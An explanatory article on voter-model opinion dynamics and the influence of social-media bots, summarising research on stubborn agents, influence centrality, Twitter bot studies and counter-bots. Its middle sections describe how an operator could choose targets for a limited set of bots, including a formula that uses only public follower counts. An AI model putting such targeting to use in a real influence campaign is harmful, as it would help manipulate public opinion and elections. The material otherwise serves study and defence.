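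The independence from N holds only if the fixed weight stays the same as the population grows. In *noisy* voter models, people also change their minds spontaneously, which acts like a fixed weight that grows with N. Suppose each individual picks an opinion at random, instead of copying, at one turn in a thousand. This is equivalent to a total fixed weight of about N/1,000, which is 1 for a group of 1,000 and 1,000 for a population of a million. The smaller group swings between near-consensus states, and the larger one stays within a couple of points of an even split. *The noisy voter model on complex networks* (2016) reports that the distribution of opinion is flat at a noise rate inversely proportional to N. Flips between near-consensus states are therefore plausible in small communities, but in a large one they require almost everybody to change opinion only by copying.

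### How long the swings take

The shape of the long-run distribution depends on the absolute weight of the fixed accounts, but the time needed to reach it depends on their weight relative to the population. With one bot of weight 1 on each side of a million individuals, every share is equally likely in the long run. But the average share takes 347,000 rounds to move halfway from its starting value to one half, or about 950 years at one round a day. Over a decade, the share would stay within a few points of where it started. Chinellato and colleagues similarly note that in an election, the switch to the other side may come only after election day, especially if there are many voters.

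*Consensus and diversity in multi-state noisy voter models* (Herrerías-Azcué and Galla, 2019) defines the time for a flip as the average time from reaching one full consensus to reaching the opposite one. The formula needs only the chances of a step up and a step down. For 1,000 individuals and weights of 0.5 on each side, it gives about 4,800 rounds, or 13 years at one round a day. For weights of 0.05, it gives about 22,000 rounds, or 60 years. Most of that longer wait consists of failed attempts, because somebody copies the opposing fixed account about once in 20 rounds, but the new opinion then has only about one chance in a thousand of spreading to everyone.

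### When the majority is right

The same distribution determines how far one can trust a majority. In 1785 the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet showed that if voters judge independently between a correct and an incorrect answer, and each is right more often than not, the majority is right more often than any one of them. In a very large group, the majority is almost certain to be right. People who copy each other don't judge independently. In *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks*, Braha and de Aguiar (2025) extended the theorem to the case where the fixed accounts on opinion 1, the correct one, outweigh those on opinion 0. In a large population, the chance that the majority is right is the chance that a draw from the Beta distribution exceeds one half. With weights of 3 and 2, each individual is right 60% of the time and the majority 69%, and adding more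 people never makes the majority certain to be right.

A paper of July 2026, Braha and de Aguiar (2026), in *Majority Correctness in Social Networks*, adds contrarians. The fixed influence on each side is a weight that can be any positive number. An individual who has picked a source copies it with probability r and adopts the opposite opinion with probability 1 − r. They call this the zealot-contrarian voter model, and they prove three things about it for a complete network:

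- If an individual is right more than half of the time, the majority of an odd number of individuals is right more often than that individual.
- If the correct side has the greater fixed weight and r is above one half, the majority is right less often than it would be if everyone listened only to the fixed accounts and never to each other.
- If r is above one half but below 1, both the individual's and the majority's chance of being right fall to one half as the population grows.

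If 1,001 individuals listened only to fixed accounts with weights of 3 and 2, the majority would be correct almost every time. If they also copied each other, it would be correct 69% of the time. Copying lowers accuracy because it makes the votes resemble each other, and a thousand votes that trace back to a few sources contain little more information than those sources.

Contrarians have a surprisingly large effect. If individuals do the opposite of what they hear 1% of the time, the distribution for 1,001 individuals is the same as if a weight of about 10 had been added to each side. An individual is then right 52% of the time and the majority 58%. In a population of a million, the added weight is about 10,000 on each side, which would far outweigh any small group of bots. The split is then typically a third of a percentage point from even, and near-consensus no longer occurs. The first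 two results also held in simulations of 501 individuals on four kinds of sparse network. The paper proposes experiments in which people answer factual questions under the influence of planted participants, so for now these results describe only the model.

### Reading polls and trends

Suppose 95% of a forum's 1,000 members hold the same opinion. Strong fixed accounts could have produced this majority, with a weight of 95 on one side and 5 on the other. The majority could also be temporary, in a forum where the fixed accounts have a weight of only 0.5 on each side. This is why Chinellato and colleagues remark that the winner of a landslide "may have no solid support". A later swing to the opposite opinion need not mean that new bots have arrived, since weak fixed accounts on both sides are enough to produce it.

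A single poll can't distinguish the two explanations, but the response to a disturbance can. If some event pushes the share down to 80%, strong accounts reverse half of the loss in about eight rounds on average. With weak accounts, the average share doesn't recover and continues to drift very slowly toward 50%. Telling the two apart would take several such episodes, or several similar forums, because chance alone moves a share of 80% by about five points either way over eight rounds.

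Analysts can also estimate the total fixed weight W from the size of the swings, since the variance formula gives W = x*(1 − x*)/variance − 1. Shares with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.15 imply a W of about 10. Braha and de Aguiar used essentially this method to estimate the fixed influence in US elections from the spread between counties. They treated the counties of a state as repeated draws from one distribution. If counties also differ for lasting reasons such as income or religion, the spread is wider and the method underestimates the fixed weight.

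*Opinion dynamics in social networks* (2022) reports that a noisy voter model, which also produces a Beta distribution of vote shares, explains data from the Lithuanian parliamentary elections of 1992, 2008 and 2012. But a good fit does not identify the cause, because spontaneous changes of mind, loyal party members and bots can all produce the same distribution.

Polling may also change the opinions it measures. In *Delayed interactions in the noisy voter model through the periodic polling mechanism* (2024), individuals respond to the latest poll instead of to each other's current opinions. When polls are far apart, their results follow a beta-binomial distribution with parameters about twice as large as without polling. With a fixed weight of 5 on each side, the standard deviation would be 0.11 instead of 0.15, and an analyst who applied the variance formula would estimate the total fixed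 weight as 20 instead of 10.

Population size matters most for judging a short trend. If opinion is near an even split, the fixed accounts have little influence and people reconsider once a day, copying alone typically moves the share holding one opinion by 12 percentage points in a month among 1,000 individuals, and by 0.4 points among a million. A ten-point swing within a month is therefore ordinary in a small forum, but in a large electorate it would need a cause that reaches many people at once.

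## Posting rate and position in the network

In a complete network, a bot's influence weight is the same for everyone. On a social media platform, people mostly see posts from accounts they follow, so a bot that dominates one person's feed may never appear in another's. Its effect on the average opinion therefore depends on how often it posts, who follows it and what else those followers read.

### A bot's share of a feed

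If an individual updates by adopting the opinion of a random post in their feed, their chance of copying a particular source is that source's share of the posts in the feed. If an ordinary individual posts once a day, a bot that posts r times a day has an influence weight of r for each of its followers. The table gives the chance that a follower copies the bot when all their other sources are ordinary individuals.

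| Bot's posts per day | Follower with 9 other sources | Follower with 99 other sources | Follower with 999 other sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 53% | 9% | 1% |
| 100 | 92% | 50% | 9% |

When a bot posts a hundred times as often, its influence on a follower grows less than a hundredfold. The increase comes close to a hundredfold if the follower's feed is crowded with other accounts' posts, but in a feed with few other posts, the bot soon has most of the follower's attention and gains little by posting more.

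A bot's influence also depends on how many people hear it. Suppose everyone in a large population hears everyone else, but only a fraction f of them also hear the bot. If the bot takes up a small part of its followers' feeds, its weight in the formulas for a complete network is roughly r × f, where r is its posting rate relative to a person's. A bot that posts 100 times as often as a person and reaches 1% of the population has about the same effect on the average as one extra stubborn person whom everyone hears.

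The approximation fails when many bots share the same followers. In an example with 1,000 individuals, 20 stubborn people who hold opinion 0 and 30 bots that hold opinion 1, each bot posts 100 times as often as a person and has ten followers. Every bot has a weight of about 1, so the formula for bots against stubborn people predicts that an average of 60% will hold opinion 1. The exact figure is 58% if no two bots share a follower, but 28% if all 30 bots have the same ten followers, even though each bot posts just as often and has just as many followers. Posting faster would raise the average to at most 34%, because the bots can do no more than make those ten followers act as stubborn accounts with opinion 1.

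Zakaria el Hjouji and colleagues looked for this effect of posting rate among Twitter users who discussed the 2016 US presidential election. In a 2018 preprint, *The Impact of Bots on Opinions in Social Networks*, they classed less than 1% of the accounts as bots and computed everyone's opinion with and without them. The bots shifted opinions significantly, which they attribute to the bots posting about 100 times as often as people. This is plausible, since 1% of accounts posting at that rate would write about half of all posts.

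They also found twice as many bots supporting Donald Trump as Hillary Clinton, yet the Clinton bots produced almost twice as large a shift. They attribute this to the Clinton bots posting 50% more often. The posting rate cannot fully explain the difference, because half as many bots posting one and a half times as often write only three-quarters as many posts. In a model of this kind, the rest must come from who followed the bots and what those followers would otherwise have thought.

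Treating posting rate as weight also assumes that followers trust an account's hundredth post of the day as much as its first. If people trusted each of a bot's posts one-fiftieth as much as a friend's, a bot that posted 100 times as often as the friend would have only twice the friend's weight. On a platform whose recommender chooses what people see, the number of posts an account writes also only roughly indicates how many of them people read.

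### The expected opinion of each individual

In a complete network, one equation for the average opinion is enough. When people have different sources, each individual needs an equation of their own. An individual's expected opinion is the long-run probability that they hold opinion 1. It equals the average of the expected opinions of their sources, with each source weighted by how often it posts:

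e_i = (sum of r_j × e_j over i's sources) / (sum of r_j over i's sources)

Here e_i is the expected opinion of individual i, r_j is the posting rate of source j, and stubborn agents keep their fixed value of 0 or 1. *Optimizing Opinions with Stubborn Agents Under Time-Varying Dynamics* (Hunter and Zaman, 2018) proves that expected opinions settle at this solution in a broad family of models, provided that a chain of sources leads from every individual to at least one stubborn agent. Where no such chain exists, people's starting opinions continue to matter.

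For example, suppose that person A hears a bot, which holds opinion 1, and person C. Person C hears A and a stubborn person, who holds opinion 0. If all four post equally often, the two equations are

a = (1 + c)/2 and c = (a + 0)/2

The solution is a = 2/3 and c = 1/3. If the bot posts nine times as often as C, the equation for A becomes a = (9 + c)/10, and the expected opinions rise to 0.95 for A and 0.47 for C. C never sees the bot's posts, so the bot influences C only through A. A's expected opinion cannot exceed 1 however often the bot posts, so C's cannot exceed one half.

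If the bot kept its original posting rate and gained C as a second follower, the expected opinions would be 0.8 for A and 0.6 for C. Their average would be 0.70, compared with 0.71 if it instead posted nine times as often. In this tiny network, adding a second follower shifts the average opinion almost as much as posting nine times as often.

### Tracing an opinion to a stubborn agent

Tracing an opinion's chain of sources back to a stubborn agent gives the same numbers, as it did on a complete network. When all four accounts post equally often, a chain that starts at A goes to the bot half of the time. A quarter of the time it goes to C and then to the stubborn person, and in the remaining quarter it goes to C and back to A, where it starts over. The chain is therefore twice as likely to end at the bot as at the stubborn person, so A's expected opinion is 2/3. When the bot posts nine times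 as often as C, the odds of ending at the bot rather than the stubborn person are 0.9 to 0.05, or 18 to 1, so A's expected opinion is about 0.95.

*Opinion dynamics in social networks* (Ghaderi and Srikant, 2012) describes the result in the same way for a model in which people average their neighbors' opinions. Each person's final opinion is a weighted average of the stubborn agents' opinions, and each agent's weight is the probability that a random walk from that person reaches that agent first.

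Many researchers also use an analogy with electrical circuits, because the methods for simplifying circuits carry over. Each person is a junction whose voltage is their expected opinion. Stubborn agents are junctions held at 0 or 1, and busier links conduct better. Vassio, Fagnani and colleagues (2013), in *Message Passing Optimization of Harmonic Influence Centrality*, give the example of people in a line with a stubborn 0 at one end and a stubborn 1 at the other. Voltage rises evenly along a row of identical resistors, so expected opinion rises evenly along the line. With two people in between, the values are 1/3 and 2/3, as for C and A. The analogy is exact if links carry equal influence in both directions, as Vassio and colleagues assume. On platforms where people follow accounts that don't follow them back, it only helps with intuition, and the equations have to be solved directly.

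### When opinions harden over time

In the voter model, an individual drops their old opinion completely every time they copy a source. In Hunter and Zaman's model, opinions lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and a reader moves some fraction of the way toward the opinion in each post they receive. That fraction can differ between people, and it can shrink over time to represent people becoming less easily persuaded. Posts may misstate their author's opinion, provided they match it on average.

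None of this changes the expected long-run opinions, as long as the weight people give to new posts does not shrink too fast. Those opinions depend only on who hears whom, how often each account posts and what the stubborn agents believe. If a reader gives the first post a weight of 1/4, the next 1/9, the next 1/16 and so on, their starting opinion permanently keeps half its weight. If they average all the posts they have seen, counting their starting opinion as one post, the weights are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and the starting opinion's weight fades to zero.

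Averaging everything also makes the random swings die out, so each person settles at their expected opinion. The expected opinions are the same in the voter model, but the swings there never stop.

Hardening makes opinions take much longer to reach equilibrium. Suppose someone has read 1,000 posts that average 0.4 and then starts seeing posts that average 0.6. If their opinion hardens because it is the average of everything they have read, they need another 1,000 posts to reach 0.5. A reader who always moves 1% of the way toward each new post gets there after about 69. Hunter and Zaman also assume that accounts' posting rates stay constant relative to each other. When a campaign floods a network for only a few weeks, opinions at the end of it can be far from the equilibrium.

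### Measuring what a group of bots does

Vassio and colleagues proposed "harmonic influence centrality", which measures how one individual affects everyone else's long-run opinion when that individual is stubborn with opinion 1 and all other stubborn agents hold 0. Hunter and Zaman adapted it to networks where the stubborn agents already disagree. Their version is the change in the average opinion when one stubborn account switches from 0 to 1 and the other stubborn accounts keep their opinions.

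For an account that is already stubborn, this change is the average chance that an opinion's chain of sources ends at that account. The bot in the example of A and C scores 0.5, the average of 2/3 and 1/3, and 0.71 when it posts nine times as often. Every chain ends at a stubborn agent, so the scores of all the stubborn agents add up to 1, and a new bot can gain influence only by reducing that of the others.

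Bots usually act in groups. *Detecting Bots and Assessing Their Impact in Social Networks* (Guenon des Mesnards, Hunter and colleagues, 2022) introduces "generalized harmonic influence centrality" to measure their joint effect, defined as the difference between people's average expected opinion with the bots in the network and without them. This effect depends on what the bots say, how much they post and where they sit in the network.

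The bots' effect also depends on what people would have thought without them. On a complete network, adding bots that all hold opinion 1 raises the average opinion by s(1 − m), where s is the bots' share of the total fixed weight and m is the average without them. For example, suppose 30 bots of weight 1 join 100 stubborn people. If 20 of those people already hold opinion 1, the bots raise the average from 20% to 38%. If 80 of them do, the bots raise it only from 80% to 85%. The bots are equally active and equally well placed in both cases, so a small shift can mean that most people already agreed with them.

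To apply the measure to Twitter, Guenon des Mesnards and colleagues detected bots with their own algorithm and trained a neural network to score users' opinions from their posts. In some networks, a limited number of bots shifted opinions by a non-trivial amount, while in others the bots had little impact, so the number of bots alone is a poor predictor of their effect.

To estimate users' opinions, Hunter and Zaman collected 27 million tweets about Brexit from some 105,000 users, and 3.2 million tweets about the Gilets Jaunes, a French protest movement, from some 40,000 users. They labeled all tweets from users with strongly partisan hashtags in their profiles as 0 or 1, depending on the user's side. A neural network trained on part of these tweets correctly labeled 86% of the remaining Brexit tweets and 83% of the remaining Gilets Jaunes tweets. They took the average score of each user's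 tweets as that user's opinion and counted anyone below 0.1 or above 0.9 as stubborn. About 23% of the Brexit users were stubborn, but only 5% of the Gilets Jaunes users.

The labels come from users' profiles, and a partisan can tweet something neutral, so some of the "errors" may be faults in the labels. Classifying users as stubborn matters more, because the model holds those users' opinions fixed. Many people who tweet only one side of an argument may well be open to persuasion. Hunter and Zaman found that moderate changes to the two cutoffs had little effect on their targeting results.

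All of these shifts are outputs of a model. The follower links and posting rates are real data, but nobody observed the same users with the bots removed. El Hjouji and colleagues found a strong correlation between the opinions their model computed from the network and the opinions in users' own tweets. This gives the model some support, but the correlation would also appear if users never influenced each other, because people tend to follow accounts they already agree with. In that case, removing the bots would not change anyone's opinion. The computed shifts estimate how much the bots would have mattered if people copied their feeds as the model assumes.

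### Which positions matter most

Because position matters so much, someone with a limited number of bots has to decide whom to target. In *Binary Opinion Dynamics with Stubborn Agents* (2013), Ercan Yildiz and colleagues studied where to place a fixed number of stubborn agents in the voter model to move the long-run average opinion most. They also showed that stubborn agents on opposite sides prevent consensus on networks in general, as they do on a complete network.

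The best place for a stubborn person depends on where the opponent is. Suppose ten people are in a line, the first also hears a stubborn opponent with opinion 0, and we can make one of the ten stubborn with opinion 1. If we convert the person at the far end, the other nine hold opinion 1 an average of 50% of the time in the long run. Converting the fifth person raises this to 78%. Converting the first person raises it to 100%, because every chain of sources then meets the converted person before the opponent. A position is valuable if the opponent's opinion has to pass through it to reach other people.

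Vassio and colleagues' measure identifies the best single person to convert in any network of this kind, given the opponents' positions. They also devised a way to compute each person's score from messages exchanged with their neighbors, without a map of the whole network. This method is exact in networks without loops but may give wrong scores in others, though it performed well in their simulations.

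A bot operator usually can't convert people outright and can only add a bot to their feeds. This makes well-connected people less attractive targets, because they often have many sources. Suppose that 100 people are linked in both directions to a central hub, and that one of them also hears a stubborn opponent with opinion 0. If the hub starts to follow a bot with opinion 1, the bot gets only 1/101 of the hub's attention, and the hub's expected opinion is 2/3. If another of the 100 follows the bot instead, the hub's expected opinion is 1/2, so the hub is the better target, but not by much. If the hub listened only to the bot and to one person who does not hear the opponent, the hub and 99 of the 100 people would have an expected opinion of 1, and the opponent's follower would have an expected opinion of 1/2.

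Vial and Subramanian (2022), in *Local non-Bayesian social learning with stubborn agents*, turned this trade-off into a formula for an operator who knows only how many followers each person has and how many accounts each person follows. All their bots are on one side and each has a single follower. The number of bots to assign to a person with f followers who follows k accounts is

k × [√(f/k)/h − 1]

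or none, if this is negative. The number h depends on the budget and is the same for everyone. With h = 5, the formula gives the following.

| Followers | Accounts followed | Bots assigned | Bots' share of the person's sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 10 | 30 | 75% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 0% |

Two people can have equally large audiences, but one may follow so many accounts that bots would be only a tiny share of them. Vial and Subramanian tested a formula for choosing targets that uses both follower and following counts. In simulations on four real networks, with about 6,300 to 4.8 million members and bots making up 0.25% of the links, the formula did more damage than targeting the people with the most followers. It also did more damage than choosing targets by PageRank, a well-known measure of importance based on the whole network. Both counts are public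 on many platforms, so an attacker would not need to know who follows whom.

In their model, unlike the voter model, people also receive news about the truth, and the bots try to make them believe something false. People learn the truth over a short period, but the bots mislead them over a longer one. This happens because a chain of sources is less likely to avoid every bot as it grows longer. If each link has a 1% chance of leading to a bot, about 90% of ten-link chains are free of bots, but fewer than 1% of 500-link chains are.

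### Tests of targeting on Twitter networks

Hunter and Zaman had more information, including the whole follower network, and compared ways of choosing targets on their Brexit and Gilets Jaunes data. They added a single agent with opinion 1 that posted as often as the average non-stubborn user, so that it would not look like spam. Targeting the users who posted most worked worst, targeting those with the most followers worked better, and targeting those with the highest harmonic influence centrality worked better still.

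The best method overall was to pick targets one at a time, each time adding the person who would raise the average opinion most given those already chosen. This avoids wasting targets on several people who share an audience, which a ranked list can do. Each new target adds less to the average opinion the more targets there already are, because some of the chains that pass through the new target would have ended at the agent anyway. For any quantity with this property, the method is guaranteed to achieve at least 63% of the best possible result.

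The average opinion rose rapidly with fewer than 100 targets, then steadily but more slowly as targets were added. When the aim was instead to push as many people as possible above an opinion of 0.5, 100 targets moved 1,197 Brexit users and 403 Gilets Jaunes users. That is about twelve and four users per target, but only 1.5% and 1% of the non-stubborn users. Hunter and Zaman suspect that Brexit was easier because it had many more people left to move, with only 7% of its non-stubborn users initially above 0.5, compared with 74% for the Gilets Jaunes.

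MIT Sloan's *How do online bots shift opinions?*, an article on an early version of this work, describes the best targets as people without firm opinions who can reach many others. It also reports Zaman's conclusion that a few bots can push disproportionately many people over a threshold in a polarized network, which makes elections highly vulnerable. However, a threshold count can overstate the change in opinion, because someone who moves from 0.49 to 0.51 counts as a full conversion. In the voter model, that person would hold opinion 1 for 51% of the time instead of 49%, and the average vote would barely change.

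### When hubs are the wrong target

Targeting people with many links works best if opinions are passed on accurately. In Brede, Restocchi and Stein's *Transmission errors and influence maximization in the voter model*, an individual misunderstands the source with probability q and adopts the opposite opinion, much like the contrarians of Braha and de Aguiar. Each time an opinion is passed on, its expected distance from an even split is multiplied by 1 − 2q. After three steps, 94% of that distance remains if q = 1%, but only 12.5% if q = 25%.

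Brede and colleagues searched by computer for the best ten people to influence in networks of 1,000, where people had three links on average and a few had very many. With 1% errors, the best targets were people with more than about 20 links. With 6%, they were a mixture of well-connected and poorly connected people, and with 25%, they were almost all people with the fewest links. When errors are frequent, an opinion has little effect beyond the first person or two, so it is better to choose people the influencer can sway directly. An influencer gets half the attention of somebody with one other source, but only 2% of the attention of a hub with 50.

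This result depends on how people update their opinions. Brede and colleagues mention a study that found the reverse under Glauber dynamics, a rule from the physics of magnets. Hubs were the best targets when noise was high, and poorly connected people were the best when it was low. Brede and colleagues also note that in their earlier work, hubs were not always best if people tended to resist influence or if the influencer had very little time.

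*Zealotry and Influence Maximization in the Voter Model* (Romero Moreno, Manino and colleagues, 2020) examines when an influencer should target people who resist its opinion but not the opposing one. In the model, a partly resistant person who is about to copy the influencer's opinion refuses with some fixed probability. In a large complete network where a fifth of the people are resistant, the best strategy depends on the influencer's budget, measured as a share of the total weight of the links between individuals. With a budget of 2%, the influencer should favor resistant people only if they refuse less than 17% of the time. This limit rises to 56% with a budget of 10% and to 89% with a budget of 40%. On networks with hubs, the influencer should spend a large budget mainly on well-connected people, but if the budget is small and resistance is strong, it should spend mostly on ordinary people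 with few links.

The network can also change in response to a bot, because people unfollow accounts. Vendeville and colleagues cite work by Klamser and colleagues on networks that rewire as opinions change. In those networks, a zealot's influence depended mainly on how many links it had and how readily people replaced their own links.

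## Bots with a mild bias, and bots that cancel each other

The bots in the earlier models always hold the same opinion. An operator may instead run an account that posts a mixture of opinions, which can push a population either way, depending on what people would say without it. In a model that Singh and colleagues published in August 2026, every bot has a strength, the fixed probability that it expresses opinion 1 when it posts. A bot of strength 0.8 posts opinion 1 four times out of five on average.

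### Copying from memory

In the voter model, an individual copies what a source thinks now. Here an individual knows only some of what each source said in the past. Everybody expresses an opinion, 0 or 1, at every time step, and the probability that an individual expresses 1 comes from this calculation:

1. For each source, count how many of the M opinions the individual remembers from that source were 1.
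2. Turn the count into an impression of the source, c1 + c2 × count. The constant c1 is a drift toward opinion 1 that is always present, and c2 is the response to each remembered 1.
3. Average the impressions, weighting each by the share of attention the individual gives that source. The shares add up to 1, and individuals may also listen to themselves.

Suppose c1 = 0.05, c2 = 0.1 and M = 5, and Ana gives Ben 60% of her attention and Cleo 40%. If three of the five opinions she remembers from Ben are 1, her impression of him is 0.35. If none of the five she remembers from Cleo are 1, her impression of Cleo is 0.05. Ana then expresses 1 with probability 0.6 × 0.35 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 23%. Singh and colleagues call this probability her belief.

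Ana may remember Ben's latest five opinions but five older ones from Cleo, for example because her connection to Cleo is slow or her feed shows old posts. The idea of limited memory comes from urn models, in which drawing a colored ball stands for expressing an opinion and adding balls stands for influence. In *A Finite Memory Interacting Pólya Contagion Network and its Approximating Dynamical Systems* (2020), the balls added after a draw are removed M draws later, and the memory window is the same for every urn. Singh and colleagues let the window differ from link to link, but its length, M, is the same for everyone.

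When c2 is positive, the rule is equivalent to a simpler one. With probability c2M, the individual copies one remembered opinion at random. Otherwise they ignore everyone and express 1 with probability c1/(1 − c2M). With the numbers above, people copy half of the time, and the other half they express 1 with probability 10%. The model is therefore a noisy voter model with delayed copying.

### What people settle on without bots

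If everyone expresses 1 with probability p, an individual remembers an average of Mp ones from each source, so the next probability is c1 + c2Mp. It stops changing when it equals p, which gives

p* = c1/(1 − c2M)

This equals the individual's own inclination. Every opinion can be traced back to someone who was not copying and who expressed 1 with probability p*, regardless of who listens to whom, how attention is divided or how old the remembered opinions are. In the example, p* is 0.1. If people remember each source's latest five opinions, the gap between the current belief and p* halves about every four steps.

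Singh and colleagues simulated ten individuals on a directed network 5,000 times, for 200 steps each, and the average share of time that each individual spent on opinion 1 approached 0.1. They call this consensus, but the individuals converge on the same probability of expressing opinion 1, not on the same opinion. At a typical moment about one of the ten expresses opinion 1, and a few steps later it may be a different one.

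### The strength threshold

Now add a bot that takes up 20% of everyone's attention. When individuals listen to the bot, they express 1 with a probability equal to its strength. They listen to each other the other 80% of the time, and half of that time they end up following their own inclination. For each opinion, then, the chance of coming straight from the bot is 20%, and the chance of coming from the individual's own inclination is 40%. In the remaining 40% of cases the individual copies an earlier opinion, whose origin has the same odds. One opinion in three therefore traces back to the bot, and everyone's long-run belief is

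(1/3) × strength + (2/3) × p*

With p* = 0.1, a bot of strength 0.8 brings everybody to 0.33, and one of strength 0.05 brings everybody to 0.083. Singh and colleagues' simulations gave the same values. In one sentence they describe the strong bot's result as lower than p*, but it is higher according to both their formula and the graph's caption.

A single bot raises everyone's long-run belief if its strength is above p*, lowers it if the strength is below, and has no effect if the two are equal, because the long-run belief is an average of the bot's strength and p*. Singh and colleagues prove this for any connected network of identical individuals with positive c2, provided a chain of influence runs from the bot to every individual. Anyone the bot cannot reach stays at p*. The network determines only how many opinions trace back to the bot, and therefore how far each person moves.

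In the example, a bot of strength 0.2 posts opinion 0 four times out of five, yet it raises everyone's belief from 10% to 13%. A bot that always posted opinion 1 would need only 2% of people's attention to produce about the same rise. Similarly, in the plain voter model on a complete network, an added bot raises the equilibrium share x* only if its strength exceeds x*.

The threshold tests the direction of a bot's influence, not its size, because a bot far above the threshold has almost no effect if few opinions trace back to it. Singh and colleagues, however, present it as a test of when a single account can "measurably steer" a network. The threshold is also hard to use on a real platform because it depends on what people would say without bots, which nobody can observe while the bots are active.

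The individuals' own inclination also limits what a bot can achieve. In the example, even a bot of strength 1 cannot raise beliefs above 40%. A lone stubborn agent faces no such limit in the plain voter model or in the averaging model of *Opinion dynamics in social networks*. In Singh and colleagues' model, the limit nearly disappears as c2M approaches 1 and people stop following their own inclination. Whether a lone bot takes over a population or only shifts it slightly therefore depends mostly on how often people form opinions without copying anyone, which has to be measured.

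### One link to the hub or a link to everyone

Singh and colleagues calculate how much the network matters when one person, the hub, is the only person the others, the "spokes", listen to. The hub listens only to itself and the bot. The table compares a bot that reaches only the hub with one that reaches all ten people. In both cases, the bot gets 20% of each listener's attention and p* = 0.1.

| Strength of the bot | Whom it reaches | Belief of the hub | Belief of each spoke |
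|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Hub only | 33% | 22% |
| 0.8 | Everyone | 33% | 33% |
| 0.05 | Hub only | 8.3% | 9.2% |
| 0.05 | Everyone | 8.3% | 8.3% |

The hub's belief is the same whether the bot links to the hub alone or to all ten people, because the hub does not listen to the spokes. If the bot links only to the hub, the spokes move half as far as the hub does, since they follow their own inclination half of the time. The average change is then 55% of what links to all ten people would produce.

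The bot linked to everyone moves people further in its own direction whether its strength is above or below p*, so an operator who can link a bot to everyone should always do so. Singh and colleagues write that the relative effectiveness of the two strategies reverses at p*, but only the order of the spokes' beliefs reverses there. They are higher with the bot linked to everyone if its strength is above p*, and lower if it is below.

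This hub is unusually easy to influence. If it divided its attention equally among 100 spokes and the bot, a bot of strength 0.8 would raise its belief only from 10% to 10.9%.

### What a longer memory does

With c1 and c2 held constant, p* rises as people remember more. The next table uses c1 = 0.05, c2 = 0.1 and a bot that gets 20% of everyone's attention.

| Opinions remembered (M) | Belief without bots (p*) | With a bot of strength 0.2 | With a bot of strength 0.8 |
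|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6% | 10% | 24% |
| 5 | 10% | 13% | 33% |
| 8 | 25% | 22% | 56% |

The same mild bot raises beliefs among people who remember five opinions but lowers them among people who remember eight. The strong bot has more influence when people remember more opinions, because they copy more and follow their own inclination less.

This effect depends on how Singh and colleagues set up the model. Each remembered 1 adds c2 to an impression, while a remembered 0 adds nothing. A longer memory therefore leaves the drift toward opinion 1 at 0.05 but reduces the drift toward opinion 0, which is 1 − c1 − c2M, from 0.75 at M = 2 to 0.15 at M = 8. If c2 were instead inversely proportional to M, memory length would not affect p*. In their urn-based version, where each draw also adds some balls of the opposite color, a longer memory moves p* toward one half, whether it starts above or below.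 So even within the model, the evidence that a longer memory favors a particular opinion is weak.

Singh and colleagues conjecture that beliefs also rise with M when individuals have different values of c1 and c2, and their simulations with M = 2, 3 and 5 are consistent with this. The conjecture follows from their equations, in which a person's long-run belief is their own drift plus contributions that arrive through chains of one, two or more sources. A contribution through n sources is multiplied by M to the power n, so every contribution grows with M if all the drifts and responses are positive.

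Memory means something different in other opinion models:

- In *Opinion dynamics under electoral shocks in competitive campaigns* (2026), voters remember their own past choices. This makes them less likely to switch, and the population freezes sooner.
- In *Opinion dynamics on directed complex networks* (2022), opinions lie on a scale and individuals keep part of their old opinion at each update, which makes opinions vary less.
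- Kaur and Sahasrabudhe (2023), in *Interacting Urns on Directed Networks with Node-Dependent Sampling and Reinforcement*, let individuals remember everything. If everyone simply reinforces what they hear and each person has the same number of links, the group settles on a proportion that depends on chance. Adding one stubborn urn, whose mixture of balls never changes, makes the final proportions predictable, provided its influence reaches everyone.

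### When bots cancel exactly

Singh and colleagues prove that, when individuals are identical, several bots leave the beliefs in a network unchanged if and only if their pulls on each individual add up to zero. A bot's pull on somebody is its share of that person's attention multiplied by its strength minus p*. Shares of attention cannot be negative, so unless every bot has a strength of exactly p*, at least one must be above p* and at least one below.

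A bot that posts less of opinion 1 than another bot may therefore still be on the same side of p*. If p* = 0.1 and a bot of strength 0.8 is already active, a second bot of strength 0.3 would dilute the first bot's influence but could not bring beliefs below 30%, however often it posted.

Singh and colleagues suggest using the condition to design counter-bots, which are bots deployed to offset other bots. The effort required depends on p*. Suppose the bot of strength 0.8 has 20% of everyone's attention, attention is proportional to the number of posts, and a counter-bot with the same audience posts opinion 0 almost every time.

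| Counter-bot posts per post by the bot | Counter-bot's share of attention | Everyone's belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 33% |
| 1 | 17% | 25% |
| 3 | 38% | 17% |
| 7 | 58% | 10% |

Opinion 0 is already at 90%, so each of the counter-bot's posts can shift opinion only slightly in that direction, and it must post seven times as often as its rival to restore p*. It would then fill more than half of everyone's feed. With p* at one half, a counter-bot that always posts 0 would need only 0.6 posts for each of its rival's. Neutralizing a campaign therefore takes many more posts when its opinion is unpopular than when half the population already expresses it.

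For two bots to cancel each other, the ratio between their shares of attention must also be the same for every individual who hears either. Suppose two people listen only to each other, apart from one bot each. The first gives 20% of their attention to a bot of strength 0.3, and the second gives 40% to a counter-bot that posts only 0. The two pulls are equal and opposite, but the first person ends at 12.7% and the second at 6.8%. The average is 9.8%, close to the original 10%, but neither person is back where they started.

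With more bots, there are more ways to balance, because several counter-bots can together match the audience of one campaign. Unless every bot has strength p*, balance requires the bots' patterns of influence to be linearly dependent. They always are when there are more bots than individuals, but the strengths must also fit that dependence.

To cancel the bots exactly, a defender would need to know p*, the strength of each hostile bot and its share of each person's attention, so a rough match is more realistic. A defender who wrongly believed p* to be 0.2 would have the counter-bot post three times as often as the hostile bot, which brings beliefs from 33% to 17% and removes about 70% of the shift. Balance on average is easier still. In *Opinion dynamics on directed complex networks*, bots that are equally likely to take either side and are linked at random balance each other across the network.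 When 200 bots among 800 ordinary people were all on one side, they shifted the whole distribution of opinions toward their own.

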